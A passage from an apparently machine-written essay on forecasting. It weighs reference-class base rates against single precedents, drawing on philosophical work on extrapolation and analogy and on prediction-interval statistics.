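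This reply fails if choosing a reference class takes as much knowledge as modeling the case, a difficulty philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. Suppose smaller classes raised test scores in one city, apparently because teachers gave each pupil more attention, and a government wants to know whether the same would happen in a second city. To be sure that the cities are alike, it might have to establish that smaller classes lead to more attention in the second city and that more attention raises scores there. But then it could answer its question without the evidence from the first city.

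The philosopher Daniel Steel's solution is to compare only the late stages of a process, through which any effect has to pass. One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mold that causes cancer in some animals much more readily than in others. To find out which animals are a good guide to humans, researchers could compare what happens near the end of the process and skip many of the earlier steps. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers this method similar to older accounts of analogy, though more detailed.

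Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, accepts that the method may help explain past effects, but doubts that it helps economists predict the effects of new policies from the statistics they prefer. Before a policy begins, nobody in the second city has responded to it, so there may be no late stages to compare. Partial knowledge can also mislead. In Khosrowi's example, extra lessons help pupils in one place get more out of school, but harm pupils in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra help. An official who knew only that extra lessons matter could get the direction of the effect wrong. Devanesan describes a similar problem in which a doctor may know what each of two drugs does alone and still have no basis for estimating what they do together in a patient who takes both.

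Khosrowi's economists want to isolate the effect of one cause, but a forecaster who uses a base rate often needs to know less. The city only has to believe that its tram line will face roughly the same mix of old pipes, strikes and bad weather as past lines did. It doesn't have to know how much each adds to the schedule, because past completion times already reflect their combined effect.

The belief used to choose a class also doesn't determine what the forecaster will find there. Fox accepted that the earlier curriculum teams were comparable to his own, but what he remembered about them contradicted the estimate he had just written down. He would not have noticed the conflict if he had kept working from the plan. Using causal beliefs to select cases is therefore importantly different from using them to produce the whole forecast, although a single precedent can also surprise someone who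 selects it before learning how it ended.

Some of what we think we know about relevance may be hindsight. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Phaecrinon says that anyone could have foreseen that writing a textbook is harder than Christmas shopping. Plato replies that the first textbook author in history would have argued the opposite: nobody can foresee traffic and crowded shops, but an author controls the work, and so should finish even earlier. That argument is plausible enough to be worrying, and it suggests that a weak causal belief is a safe basis for choosing a class only if people on different sides would have accepted it before they saw the results.

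### The case for a single precedent

One advantage of a single precedent over a percentage is that critics can more easily see what to attack. Hesse set out analogies as a table with a column for each case and a row for each property. Someone who doubts the argument can check in each row whether the similarity is real and relevant to the conclusion.

The Stanford encyclopedia discusses the argument that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. The cold seems to make Antarctica a better match for Mars today than for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, even though ancient Mars was less like Antarctica. Critics can find this flaw because the argument mentions the cold. If someone instead claimed that 30% of comparable environments contain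 life, critics would first have to find out which environments counted as comparable.

People who rely on a rate can also be unaware that they have chosen a class. Roth and Tolbert retell the historian John Hope Franklin's story of an evening at his club in Washington, when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she probably relied on the share of black people there who were attendants. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin didn't. If she had stated her reasoning, anyone could have asked why she relied on race and not on clothes.

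This advantage depends on how people present their forecasts. If a forecaster publishes the list of cases, the rule for including them and the reasons for the rule, critics can attack the class too. But 40 cases are harder to check than one, and critics may never learn what the forecaster left out. An advocate of a precedent can also be vague, for example by calling a country "another Vietnam" without saying what the two have in common.

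### What one case cannot show

The main argument against relying on one precedent is that a single outcome doesn't show how much outcomes vary. Determination rules often have exceptions, and one case won't reveal them. The traveler who learned about Portugal from one speaker might try the same method in Switzerland, meet someone from Zurich, and conclude that the Swiss speak German. The conversation wouldn't show that many of them speak French or Italian. Davies's later paper, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), uses "uniformity" for the statistical counterpart of determination that allows exceptions.

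A simple measure of how uniform a class is is how often two members picked at random had the same outcome. If 95% of a country's people share a native language, two of them will match at least 90% of the time (0.95²), so listening to one person is a good way to predict another's language. At the failure rate that Fox recalled, two curriculum teams will match only 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A forecaster needs several cases to tell how uniform a class is.

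For quantities such as costs and completion times, standard statistics shows how much the first few cases help. Suppose the past cases and the new one come from the same bell-shaped distribution. The range that should contain the new outcome 95% of the time is

x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past cases, x̄ is their average, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer cases from which to estimate s.

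| Past cases | Distance from the average to either end of the range |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 15.6 standard deviations |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 2.0 |

A single case gives no standard deviation, and two cases give a range too wide to be useful. If one earlier curriculum team took seven years and another took ten, the formula gives 8.5 years plus or minus 33. Adding a third team that took 8.5 years reduces the margin to about 7.5 years. So a class of two is not much better than a single precedent in this respect, but most of the improvement comes by the fifth case.

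Defenders of the single case can answer that scientists sometimes generalize from one careful experiment. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks this can be legitimate when the scientists control the materials well and their background knowledge is secure. But that background knowledge includes the fact that samples of the material behave alike, which people learned by testing more than one. A historian who had studied a single curriculum team could perhaps explain why it took eight years, but would need to know about other teams to say whether eight years was unusual.
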